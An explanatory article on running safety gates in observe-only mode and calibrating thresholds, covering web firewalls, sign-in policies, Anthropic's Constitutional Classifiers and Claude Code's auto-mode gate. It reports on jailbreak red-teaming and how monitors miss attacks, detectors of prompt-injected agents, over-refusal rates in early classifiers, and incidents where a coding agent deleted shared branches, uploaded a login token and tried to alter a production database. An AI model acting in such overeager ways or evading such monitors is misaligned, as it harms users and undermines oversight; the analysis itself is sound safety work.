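# Running safety gates in observe-only mode before they block: staged rollout and threshold setting

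## What observe-only mode is and what its logs can show

A safety gate is an automated check that can stop a request, message, payment or action. Examples include spam filters, web firewalls, card-fraud filters and the classifiers that companies put around language models. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a paper on such classifiers, describes the simplest arrangement, in which the application sends each prompt and response to the classifier. In this setup, the classifier returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, and the application passes or blocks the pair accordingly. Many gates first compute a score and flag every item whose score exceeds a threshold. A badly chosen threshold either stops a lot of harmless traffic or lets harm through.

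Operators often run a new gate in observe-only mode before letting its decisions take effect. The gate checks live traffic and logs what it would have blocked or allowed, but everything goes through. This mode has many names. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, calls it count mode in its web firewall and, in *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, detect mode for its filter on AI applications. Microsoft calls it report-only mode for sign-in policies and audit mode for rules that restrict what software may do on a company's computers. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* calls it "Inspect only" for traffic to its Gemini models, where the alternative is "Inspect and block violations". It is also called shadow, log-only, monitor, simulate, silent or advisory mode.

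Replay is similar to observe-only mode, but the operator runs the gate over recorded past traffic instead of live traffic. It takes few resources and can be repeated with different settings on the same data. The documentation of ezrules, an open-source rule engine, recommends replay for a first calibration and live observation afterwards, because current traffic may differ from the recorded traffic. Seasons change, new types of transaction appear, and an upstream system may start to encode its data differently.

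### From replay to enforcement

Operators in different fields have settled on much the same order. They test the gate on past traffic, run it in observe-only mode on live traffic, have people review a sample of the flags, set the threshold, enforce it on a small share of traffic, and then extend enforcement to more. Throughout, they can quickly return to observe-only mode. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists similar steps for controllers that learn by trial and error, with full deployment only after the team has tested monitoring and rollback. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gives nearly the same order for Microsoft's software rules.

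AWS gives the most concrete procedure for moving the ready-made rules of its web firewall from counting matching requests to blocking them. The operator queries a week of logs to find which rules match most often and checks whether the matches are attacks or ordinary use. For example, a content management system that accepts HTML can set off the rule against cross-site scripting (planting hostile code in a web page), and an interface that accepts large uploads can set off the rule on request size. The operator writes exceptions for such cases, then switches rules to blocking one at a time, starting with the rule that has the fewest matches and the lowest risk of false positives. After each switch, the operator monitors the results for 24 to 72 hours. If a rule blocks legitimate traffic, the operator returns it to count mode and writes more exceptions. AWS recommends at least two more weeks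 of monitoring after the last switch.

Microsoft also starts with the rule that triggered least, and repeats the cycle for each group of machines in turn. Starting with that rule keeps early disruption low, but the order doesn't reflect which rules stop the most attacks, and a rule that never matched anything would go first. Some of Microsoft's rules also have an intermediate setting that shows users a warning they can click through.

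Enforcing for a small share of traffic is a practice from software releases, where engineers call it canarying. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines this as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change and its evaluation. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%. This also makes the fault hard to see in the overall figures, so engineers have to compare the small group with the rest. Google considers it risky to compare the whole system before and after the change instead, because other things may change over the same period. It also strongly advises against overlapping trials because they contaminate each other's signals.

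Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* describes a tool that plans how to gradually extend enforcement of a new sign-in policy. The tool divides staff into five phases, starting with small, low-risk groups. If the policy blocks more than 10% of sign-ins in any phase, the rollout pauses. A report-only copy of the policy keeps running for all users during the rollout, so administrators can still collect data on people who are not yet subject to enforcement.

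### Error rates and a worked example

Five rates describe how a gate performs, and they differ mainly in what they divide by. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful. The flag rate is the share of all items that the gate flags, rightly or wrongly. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the gate flags. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that the gate does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

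Suppose a gate checks a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its false positive rate is 0.4% and its miss rate is 10%. One day then looks like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 4,000 | about 4,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 995,900 | about 995,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 90 out of 4,090, or 2.2%. About one flag in 45 is right, although the gate catches nine harmful actions in ten and leaves 99.6% of harmless ones alone. With base rate b, miss rate m and false positive rate f, the general formula is:

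precision = b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f)

When b is tiny, the second term of the denominator is much larger than the first. Perfect detection would raise precision in the example only from 2.2% to 2.4%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 4.3%. On a test set in which half the items were harmful, the same gate's precision would be 99.6%.

The classic statement of the problem is Axelsson's 2000 paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. It describes a hypothetical small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. Axelsson also considered a limit of 100 false alarms a day. At most two alarms could be true, so precision would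 be around 2%, and he expected the security officer to have stopped caring by then. He was concerned with alarms that a person has to answer. A gate that blocks actions works without anyone's attention, so the harm from its low precision comes from the harmless actions it stops.

A detector of hijacked AI agents can score well in tests and still raise mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls for signs that planted instructions have taken the agent over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a randomly chosen attacked session would score higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 88% of the time. If attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one, a precision of 7.6%.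 In the eleven earlier evaluations the paper audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

Their second finding is more directly relevant to observe-only mode. When they changed only the proportion of harmless sessions that resemble attacks, the detector's precision varied between 3.9% and 11.7%. The false positive rate therefore depends on both the gate and its traffic, and a figure from somebody else's test set may be off by a factor of two or three.

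*HALLMARK* (2026), a study of language models that check citations, finds that a benchmark can identify the better of two gates when only the base rate changes. At a 2% base rate, one of the better models had a precision of 4.0%, so roughly 24 of every 25 flags were false, but the models ranked in the same order at every base rate. Real traffic tends to differ from a benchmark in other ways too. When Abbasi and colleagues reduced the share of tool calls that used tools familiar from training, the ranking of their detectors changed when that share was near 50% and reversed below it. For a gate on agents whose tools keep changing, this seems a good reason to observe two candidates side by side on live traffic before dropping one.

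### Visible friction, hidden misses

Logs from observe-only mode measure friction well, meaning the trouble a gate would cause to harmless traffic. In the example, the flag rate is 0.409% and the false positive rate is 0.400%. The two are close because harm is so rare, so an operator can estimate the false positive rate from the flag rate without reviewing any flags. The operator can also use the logs to break friction down by customer, tool or hour of the day and find, for example, a single harmless workflow that causes half the flags.

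AWS warns that count mode generally produces more matches than production will. A request that matches a counting rule continues to later rules, which may match it too, whereas a blocking rule would end its evaluation. Adding up the matches of several rules therefore overstates how many requests the firewall would block.

Microsoft's report-only mode never asks users for a second proof of identity, even when a policy would require one. It logs "User action required" instead, so the log doesn't show whether the user would have passed the check or given up.

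Observe-only mode can have side effects. Report-only policies that check a device's compliance can repeatedly prompt people on Macs, iPhones and Android phones to choose a certificate until the device complies. In the AWS firewall, rules in count mode still label requests, and other rules can block requests based on those labels.

Misses are harder to find, because only ten of the roughly 996,000 unflagged actions in the example are harmful. A reviewer sampling unflagged actions at random would find one miss in about 100,000. The absence of an alarm is almost always correct, whatever the quality of the detector, which Axelsson called the base-rate fallacy in reverse. In the example, 99.999% of unflagged actions are harmless, and the figure would still be 99.99% if the gate caught nothing.

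The number of flags is hardly more informative. A broken gate that flagged 0.4% of actions at random would log about 4,000 flags a day, compared with 4,090 from the working gate, and an ordinary change in traffic would hide the difference. Reviewing the flags does expose the broken gate, since a sample of 400 would contain about nine harmful actions from the working gate and almost certainly none from the broken one. But the review doesn't show how many harmful actions the gate missed. If it catches 90 a day, the total could be 100 or 1,000, and the log would look nearly the same.

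Estimates of the miss rate therefore tend to come from outside the logs. Axelsson defines the detection rate, which is one minus the miss rate, as the result of testing a detector against scenarios that the tester knows to be intrusions. Such a test is informative about the kinds of attack the tester thought of, but its results may carry over poorly to other kinds. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one benchmark of agent attacks, and none did better than chance on a second benchmark, although one of the designs reached an AUROC of 0.996 when they trained and tested it within the second.

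Staged enforcement has the same imbalance. With 5% of traffic under enforcement, the example gate would wrongly block about 200 actions a day and stop four or five harmful ones. Complaints about the wrongly blocked actions would arrive quickly, but a change in the amount of harm would take far longer to notice, if anyone could measure it. An automatic brake like the one in Microsoft's tool also measures friction, and it would detect only a large increase, because the example gate's flag rate could grow more than twentyfold before reaching 10%.

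### Two ways to set the threshold

The simpler way to set the threshold is to limit the flag rate. The operator decides how many flags a day the users or reviewers can handle, then sets the threshold so that only that many logged scores a day exceed it. If the limit is 1,000 flags per million actions, the threshold is the score that only the top 0.1% of actions exceed. This method requires no labels, and a day or two of logs may be enough for a first value.

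Some products offer only coarse threshold settings. In AWS's Bedrock Guardrails, a content filter set to HIGH blocks text even when its confidence that the text is harmful is LOW. The AWS documentation suggests running the filter in detect mode, checking what it would have blocked, and choosing a weaker setting if that is too much. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduces a newer detect-only interface for AI agents that returns numeric scores for severity and confidence, so operators can set their own thresholds.

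A false-alarm budget limits the number of false alarms but does not control the miss rate, which depends on where the threshold falls. Axelsson's 100 false alarms a day is one such budget. A gate can stay within a budget that seems tolerable and still catch few of the actions it is meant to stop.

The other way starts from the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, C_false the cost of stopping a harmless item and C_miss the cost of letting a harmful one through. Flagging the item has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and passing it has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

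p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the gate should stop even an action that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. In a day of the worked example, counting a false block as one unit of harm, the 100 harmful actions would do 100,000 units of harm without the gate. With it, 4,000 false blocks and ten misses add up to 14,000. The gate is therefore well worth having even though its precision is only 2.2%. It would do more harm than good only if a miss were less than about 44 times as bad as a false block.

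These daily totals measure the gate as a whole, while the formula applies to an item scored right at the threshold. An operator who lowers the threshold should check whether at least one in 1,001 of the additional flags is harmful. The harmful share of all flags will be higher because it includes the obvious cases.

The formula also requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 1% of the items to which the gate assigns a probability of 1% must really be harmful. Raw scores are seldom calibrated in this way. Suppose a classifier was trained on a set in which half the examples were harmful, and is well calibrated on that mixture. A score of 0.9 then means odds of nine to one in favour of harm. In traffic where one action in 10,000 is harmful, the odds before seeing the score are one to 9,999. Multiplying the two gives a probability of about 0.09%, just below the 0.1% threshold. This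 correction assumes that harmful and harmless items each look the same in traffic as they did in training, which is hard to trust given the results on unfamiliar tools. Checking calibration directly also takes a lot of work, since a reviewer would have to read about 3,000 actions near the threshold to expect three harmful ones.

The formula that weighs misses against false blocks may call for more flags than users will tolerate, in which case the flag budget sets the threshold. The operator can still use the formula to work out the weighting that the budget implies. If 1 in 100 flags right at the threshold is harmful, the operator is treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false block, and can ask whether that ratio is defensible.

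### How much review rare events need

Reviewers read only a sample of the flags, so when harmful actions are rare, their estimate of precision has a wide margin of error. Suppose they read 400 random flags and find nine harmful actions. The best estimate of precision is 2.25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 4%. (The method for computing such an interval captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples.) This is usually good enough for a decision about friction, because nearly all the flags are false whether precision is 1% or 4%.

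A random sample of unflagged items will most likely contain no misses, in which case the rule of three gives an upper bound on the miss rate. If the true rate of harm among unflagged items is p, the chance that n random items are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. So after reviewing n items without finding a miss, an operator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. The rule also applies to pilot groups. If 300 employees try a new sign-in policy and none loses access, the policy might still lock out 1% of the staff.

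In the example, if reviewers read 3,000 unflagged actions and find none harmful, the rule puts the rate of harmful actions among unflagged ones at no more than one in 1,000. With 996,000 unflagged actions a day, the gate could still be missing almost 1,000 harmful actions while catching 90, a miss rate of about 92%. To show that the gate catches at least half of the harmful actions, reviewers would have to read about 33,000 unflagged actions without finding a harmful one. Lowering the bound to the true rate of one in 100,000 would take 300,000 reviews with no harmful action found, or 5,000 hours at a minute each. Reviewers would probably find at least one, since a sample of that size contains three on average.

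All these figures assume that the sample is random, that the reviewers recognise harm, and that the items are independent. The last assumption is doubtful when one attacker sends many similar requests. Reviewers will probably find more misses by reading mostly items that scored just below the threshold, provided the score is reasonably accurate. But they learn little this way about attacks that the gate scores close to zero, which may be the most worrying.

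More logs narrow the intervals around an estimate, but they do not help when the gate, an earlier gate or a human reviewer has shaped the data. Once a filter declines a payment, nobody learns whether it was fraudulent, so the known outcomes cover only the payments that got through. If doctors act on an alert and the patient recovers, the alert later looks like a false alarm. An AI agent that meets a refusal may also try another route, which it had no reason to do while the gate was in observe-only mode.

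## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: a threshold set from chat traffic

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, runs automated classifiers alongside them to keep users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Constitutional Classifiers are named after their "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what Claude may and may not help with. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model writes large numbers of example conversations, some that the rules allow and some that they forbid, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get a model to answer most questions in a field despite its safety training.

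*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a first version with two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads Claude's reply as it appears and, after every token (a word or part of a word), estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. The reply stops when an estimate exceeds the threshold, so a long reply gives the classifier many chances to stop harmless text by mistake.

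### Over-refusal in the first versions

The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. Sharma and colleagues had put robustness first, and red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000-plus hours of trying. But hardly anyone who chats with Claude is building a weapon, so nearly all of the refusals must have been false positives, which is too many for a general chat service.

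The team then described many more harmless topics in the constitution, made the training examples more varied, and recalibrated the thresholds. After these changes, classifiers covering the same weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic.

Anthropic's researchers also trained a narrower version that covered only chemical weapons. To set its thresholds, they tried many combinations of prompt and reply thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. They measured false positives partly on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. On conversations with several turns, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate. On single questions, the limit was 5%. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts for testing needless refusals, the classifiers could add at most 5 percentage points. False positives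 from both checks count toward the same limits, so a stricter check on prompts leaves less room for false positives from the check on replies.

On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for a wider audience, describes the increase as not statistically significant. This means that chance alone could plausibly produce a gap of this size between two refusal rates measured on 5,000 conversations each, which is true if Claude already refuses more than about 0.8% of conversations without the classifiers. The classifiers may still have caused extra refusals. A symmetric interval around 0.38 that includes zero also includes 0.76, so the data fit an increase twice as large as well as they fit no increase.

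A paired comparison would be more informative. If both versions of Claude answered the same 5,000 conversations, and the classifiers only add refusals, then the 19 extra refusals are all conversations that the classifiers stopped. The 95% interval would then be roughly 0.21% to 0.55%, or 10 to 28 conversations, which excludes zero. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

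### A cheap probe in front of a costlier classifier

The first version increased the compute needed to run Claude by 23.7%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) considered this increase and the extra refusals to be limits on its practical use, and they also wanted a gate that was harder to get around. They first replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt. This made the gate more robust but increased its compute use by 50%. They then built a cascade, in which a small classifier screens everything and a larger one reads only what the small one flags. In the final version, a probe replaces the small classifier.

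As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training and adds the results to get a score for harm. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a medium-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The score is a moving average over recent tokens, so one odd token is less likely to trigger the probe.

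When the probe's score exceeds its threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which the team trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The gate then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are logits, the natural logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. Suppose the probe's score is 3, or odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of harm, and the classifier's is −6, or about 400 to 1 against. The final score is (0.55 × 3) + (0.45 × −6) = −1.05, or odds of nearly 3 to 1 against harm. A confident classifier can outweigh the probe, but the probe's score still affects the result. Cunningham and colleagues kept the probe because it makes different mistakes from the classifier. On recorded attacks, the probe's and classifier's scores agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe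 and classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone.

Many false positives are acceptable from the probe because it refuses nothing by itself. In live traffic, it escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, the second classifier would process 55,000 and the gate would flag 500. The other 54,500 would take some extra computing time, but their users would get answers as usual. If the probe made the final decision at the same threshold, it would refuse 110 times as many exchanges as the complete system.

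Misses at the first stage are more serious, because the second classifier never reads a harmful exchange that the probe scores too low. The first threshold should therefore be low enough to escalate almost everything harmful, though the compute needed for escalations limits how low it can go. In the earlier cascade, the team set the small classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of their own red-teaming examples, which meant escalating about 10% of traffic. The small classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one, but it accounted for 77% of the total because it read every exchange. With a probe that needs almost no compute, nearly all of the total goes to the escalated exchanges.

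### Calibrating on WildChat

To compare their systems, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the older pair and of the exchange classifier so that each would flag 0.1% of WildChat. In the cascade, they set the larger classifier's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% on its own. They used the same rate in the offline experiments that led to the final system, but they don't say how they set its threshold for live traffic.

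With a public dataset, the team can calibrate a gate before release and recalibrate it for each new version without reading customers' conversations. But the resulting threshold is right for live traffic only if the highest scores are about as common there as in the dataset. The table shows how the systems did in production, with costs relative to the older pair. Its last column counts serious attacks, meaning those that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

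| System | Flag rate in production | Computing cost | Serious attacks found by red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply classifiers | 0.073% | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 0.036% | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe and classifier | 0.050% | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 |

The 0.1% budget would allow 1,000 flags per million queries. The older pair produced 730, the exchange classifier 380 and the cascade 360. WildChat therefore overstated the production flag rate by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8, and no single correction would have worked for all three systems. Part of the cascade's gap arises because the large classifier can flag an exchange only if the small one has already flagged it. The systems also protected different Claude models, and their users may have asked about different things.

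An operator whose users would tolerate 0.1% could lower the exchange classifier's threshold to catch more attacks. The robustness comparison is also harder to interpret because the final system flagged nearly 40% more traffic than the cascade. Some of its better result against red-teamers may come from a more sensitive threshold rather than a better classifier.

Sample size also matters when the allowed flag rate is this low. If a team calibrated on 10,000 conversations, only ten would score above the threshold, and the true flag rate on the same kind of traffic could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. With a million conversations, the true rate would be within about 6% of the estimate. A larger sample of WildChat would not, however, correct for the differences between WildChat and Claude's own traffic.

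### A month in observe-only mode

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the final system in observe-only mode on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system escalated 5.5% of queries and flagged 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Because of the December holidays, fewer students may have asked about chemistry and biology than during term.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a blog post about the paper, describes the result as "a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries" and an 87% drop from the original system. The paper supports neither description as worded. The system only logged its verdicts, so it refused nothing, and Cunningham and colleagues do not report reviewing the flagged queries to see how many were harmless. The 0.05% figure is still an upper limit on the false positive rate.

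The 87% figure compares 0.05% with the first version's 0.38%, but these are different measures. The 0.38% is an increase in refusals among 5,000 conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is a share of queries to a later model, using a system trained to recognise a wider range of weapons. Counting queries instead of conversations could alone make a large difference. If each conversation contained five queries and flags occurred independently, a gate that flagged 0.073% of queries would affect 0.36% of conversations.

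The paper's table gives that 0.073% as the production rate of the older pair. Compared with that rate, the final system reduced flags by about a third. Even this comparison is a little uncertain, because the production rates come from the first week after deployment according to a figure caption, but the 0.05% comes from the month-long run according to the text.

An older gate may also have removed some of the traffic before it reached the new system. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 launch announcement for Claude Fable 5 that it had long used classifiers to block a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The older systems in the paper had also been in production, so one of them was quite possibly protecting Sonnet 4.5 in December. Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether one was, or how the new system would have counted exchanges that another gate had already stopped.

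If an older gate stopped a prompt before Claude replied, the probe would have had no reply to score, and the 0.05% would cover only the remaining traffic. The older systems blocked between 0.036% and 0.073% of queries. If the new system would have flagged all of those as well, its flag rate without the older gate would be between 0.086% and 0.123%, roughly double the published 0.05%. Retries could instead inflate the published figure, since a blocked user may rephrase the question several times and set off the new gate more than once. An operator can remove most of this ambiguity by logging both gates' verdicts on every item, including prompts the older gate stops, and reporting how many items each gate flagged alone.

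### Estimating the misses

The observe-only run could not show how many harmful exchanges the system missed, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated the system's robustness by red-teaming. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on some 198,000 attempts and found one serious attack, after 30 hours of work. None found a universal jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions.

One success in 198,000 attempts is the lowest rate of the four systems, but a single success is weak evidence for ranking them. If the final system were only as robust as the cascade, red-teamers would find 1.7 serious attacks on average in that many attempts, and one or none about 48% of the time. If it were only as robust as the older pair, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but they aren't, because one person may refine the same idea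 over thousands of prompts. The team had also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the cascade and the final system.

A rate per attempt also differs from a miss rate, because it reflects how much work a paid attacker needs to find a way through. Nobody knows what share of the harmful requests in ordinary traffic would succeed. A miss rate is easier to measure for known kinds of attack. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts for the chemical-weapons version, and 4.4% of them got through, compared with 86% without the classifiers. But when the company opened a demonstration of such a system to the public in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak within the week. Participants in the cascade's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the programme found one with considerable effort and automated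 tools.

### Thresholds on new data and new models

A threshold can fail much worse than the WildChat one did. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained simple probes on five open models to separate plainly harmful requests from ordinary ones, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of a sample of harmful requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that can sound dangerous, the probes wrongly flagged between 0% and 1.2%. Schwarz then applied the same thresholds to 70 pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, on the same topic. Analysing a malicious program after a break-in, for example, uses much the same vocabulary as adapting it for a new attack. On these pairs, the probes still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 68.6% to 98.6% of the harmless ones.

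New thresholds solved only part of the problem. After Schwarz refitted them on pairs of this kind, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate was still 22.9% to 32.9%, because many harmless requests scored higher than harmful ones from other pairs. Classifiers trained on such pairs lowered this average to 3.6% to 11.4% on the three models tested. If recalibration leaves both error rates high, the operator probably needs to retrain the gate.

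The pairs are synthetic and deliberately difficult. The probes were also much simpler than Anthropic's system, which was trained on many harmless science examples and has a second classifier behind the probe. Still, Cunningham and colleagues found that their own probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did. A low flag rate on general chat is weak evidence of how often a gate will flag chemists' harmless questions, so a team could also calibrate on a separate set of those questions.

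Replacing the model behind a gate can also make the gate's threshold unsuitable. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, studied a non-safety gate that decides when an assistant should offer a hint during a conversation. The thresholds that kept each of six models within a 2% false-alarm budget differed by more than a factor of three. In the worst case, one model lost 28 points of F1 when it ran at another model's threshold. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines precision with the share of real cases caught. A model's overall performance didn't predict whether using another model's threshold would cause more false alarms or fewer.

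Anthropic's probe is especially prone to this problem because it uses the activations of the model it protects. A new Claude model needs a new probe, and its scores may be on a different scale. The final threshold applies to a weighted sum, so changing only the second classifier can also make the threshold wrong. A new constitution changes which exchanges should score highly. After any of these changes, the old flag rate is no longer good evidence, and the operator needs to recalibrate and run the gate in observe-only mode again.

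### Block rates for newer Claude models

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many queries and the new safeguards cover much more: cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. A false positive also does less harm, because a less capable Claude model answers the flagged request and the user sees a notice. Under the cost formula for thresholds, this justifies a lower threshold.

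Anthropic separately restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI, weakening its answers without telling the user. The company estimated that this restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). Users can't complain about a gate if they don't know it has acted, so the company loses one of the usual ways to find false positives.

For biology, Anthropic reversed the usual rollout order by enforcing a very broad gate from the first day. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knowingly blocked almost all biology queries because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this reduced biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic also checked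 that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research content, but it published no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came with more misses.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* (September 2026) reports 60% fewer false positives from the newest cybersecurity safeguards. Part of this reduction comes from a rule change that lets users search for software vulnerabilities, so the gate should now allow some requests that it was previously right to block. The Fable 5.1 system card adds that Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model is more capable at cyberattacks, and that some harmless uses will remain blocked.

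These figures are averages over many kinds of user, so a gate that leaves 95% of sessions unaffected can still block a large share of a working scientist's questions. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% without interference from its safeguards and 55.56% with it, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

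## Claude Code's auto mode: a gate judged against human approvals

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. At first it asked the user to approve nearly every edit and command. In March 2026, Anthropic added auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports how often this gate errs. The real dangerous actions used to test the gate came partly from prompts that employees had denied, so the measured miss rate depends on how carefully people had read the prompts that the gate would replace.

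Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes cases where Claude deleted remote branches (shared copies of work in progress) after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to run changes against a production database. The gate should stop actions like these, which Anthropic calls overeager because the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would allow.

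### What the gate checks

Most actions skip the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without a check because this changes nothing. It also allows edits inside the project folder because the user can review them later through version control. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

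Users can write rules that always allow certain commands. Auto mode keeps narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter. It suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because such a rule would let the most dangerous commands bypass the gate.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, the commands it has run or is about to run. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which could sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and the output of its tools, which could contain instructions planted by an attacker. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. A version that read only the tool calls had the lowest miss rate, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. With the chosen design, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks one from a list, the classifier can't check whose job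 it is, because the list is tool output.

Like the newer Constitutional Classifiers, the gate has a first stage that uses little compute and a more thorough second stage. Both stages use the same language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the March version) and the same prompt except for the final instruction. The first stage is told to err on the side of blocking and answers yes or no in a single token. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons step by step before deciding.

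Neither stage has a published numerical threshold. Anthropic sets the gate's strictness in words, through the final instructions, more than twenty rules about what to block, and a list of exceptions. Companies can edit the rules and describe which systems they trust. By default, the classifier treats only the working directory and the remote copies configured for its repository as trusted, so it may block harmless uploads to a company's own cloud storage until an administrator adds that storage to the trusted systems.

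After a denial, the agent is told to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to the user. After a false block, therefore, the agent usually has to retry only once. If false blocks occurred independently in 0.4% of checked actions, an agent would reach twenty after about 5,000 checked actions. In practice they probably cluster, since a gate that wrongly blocks one deployment command will likely block the next.

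In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run when it reached either limit, because there was no user to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. This prevents false blocks from ending a long job, but it also removes a limit on how many other routes an overeager agent can try.

### Error rates from recorded actions

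Anthropic tested the gate on three sets of actions before release:

| Test set | Error measured | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by employees | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

On employees' traffic, the first stage flagged about 850 calls and the second cleared about 810 of them, leaving 40 blocks.

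The tests on real actions replayed past actions. None of Anthropic's posts about auto mode describes a live observe-only stage. In such a stage, users would have kept answering prompts while the gate recorded its own verdict on each one, and reviewers could have concentrated on the disagreements. That stage still wouldn't have shown how blocking changes an agent's later actions.

Anthropic calculated the 0.4% false positive rate as if all the employees' calls were harmless, and it doesn't describe reviewing the 40 that the gate blocked. If one call in 1,000 was harmful and the gate caught 83% of those, about eight of the 40 blocks were correct and the false positive rate was closer to 0.32%. The denominator is a larger source of uncertainty, because Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 10,000 calls include file reads and project edits, which skip the classifier. If half of the calls skipped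 it, the rate among checked calls would be 0.8%.

A small false positive rate per action can also add up over a session. With a rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block. Gusto, a payroll software company, found a denial in about 10% of its session transcripts. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about customers, takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. The figure would be the same if every denial had been a mistake, so somebody would have to read the denials to find out whether they were correct.

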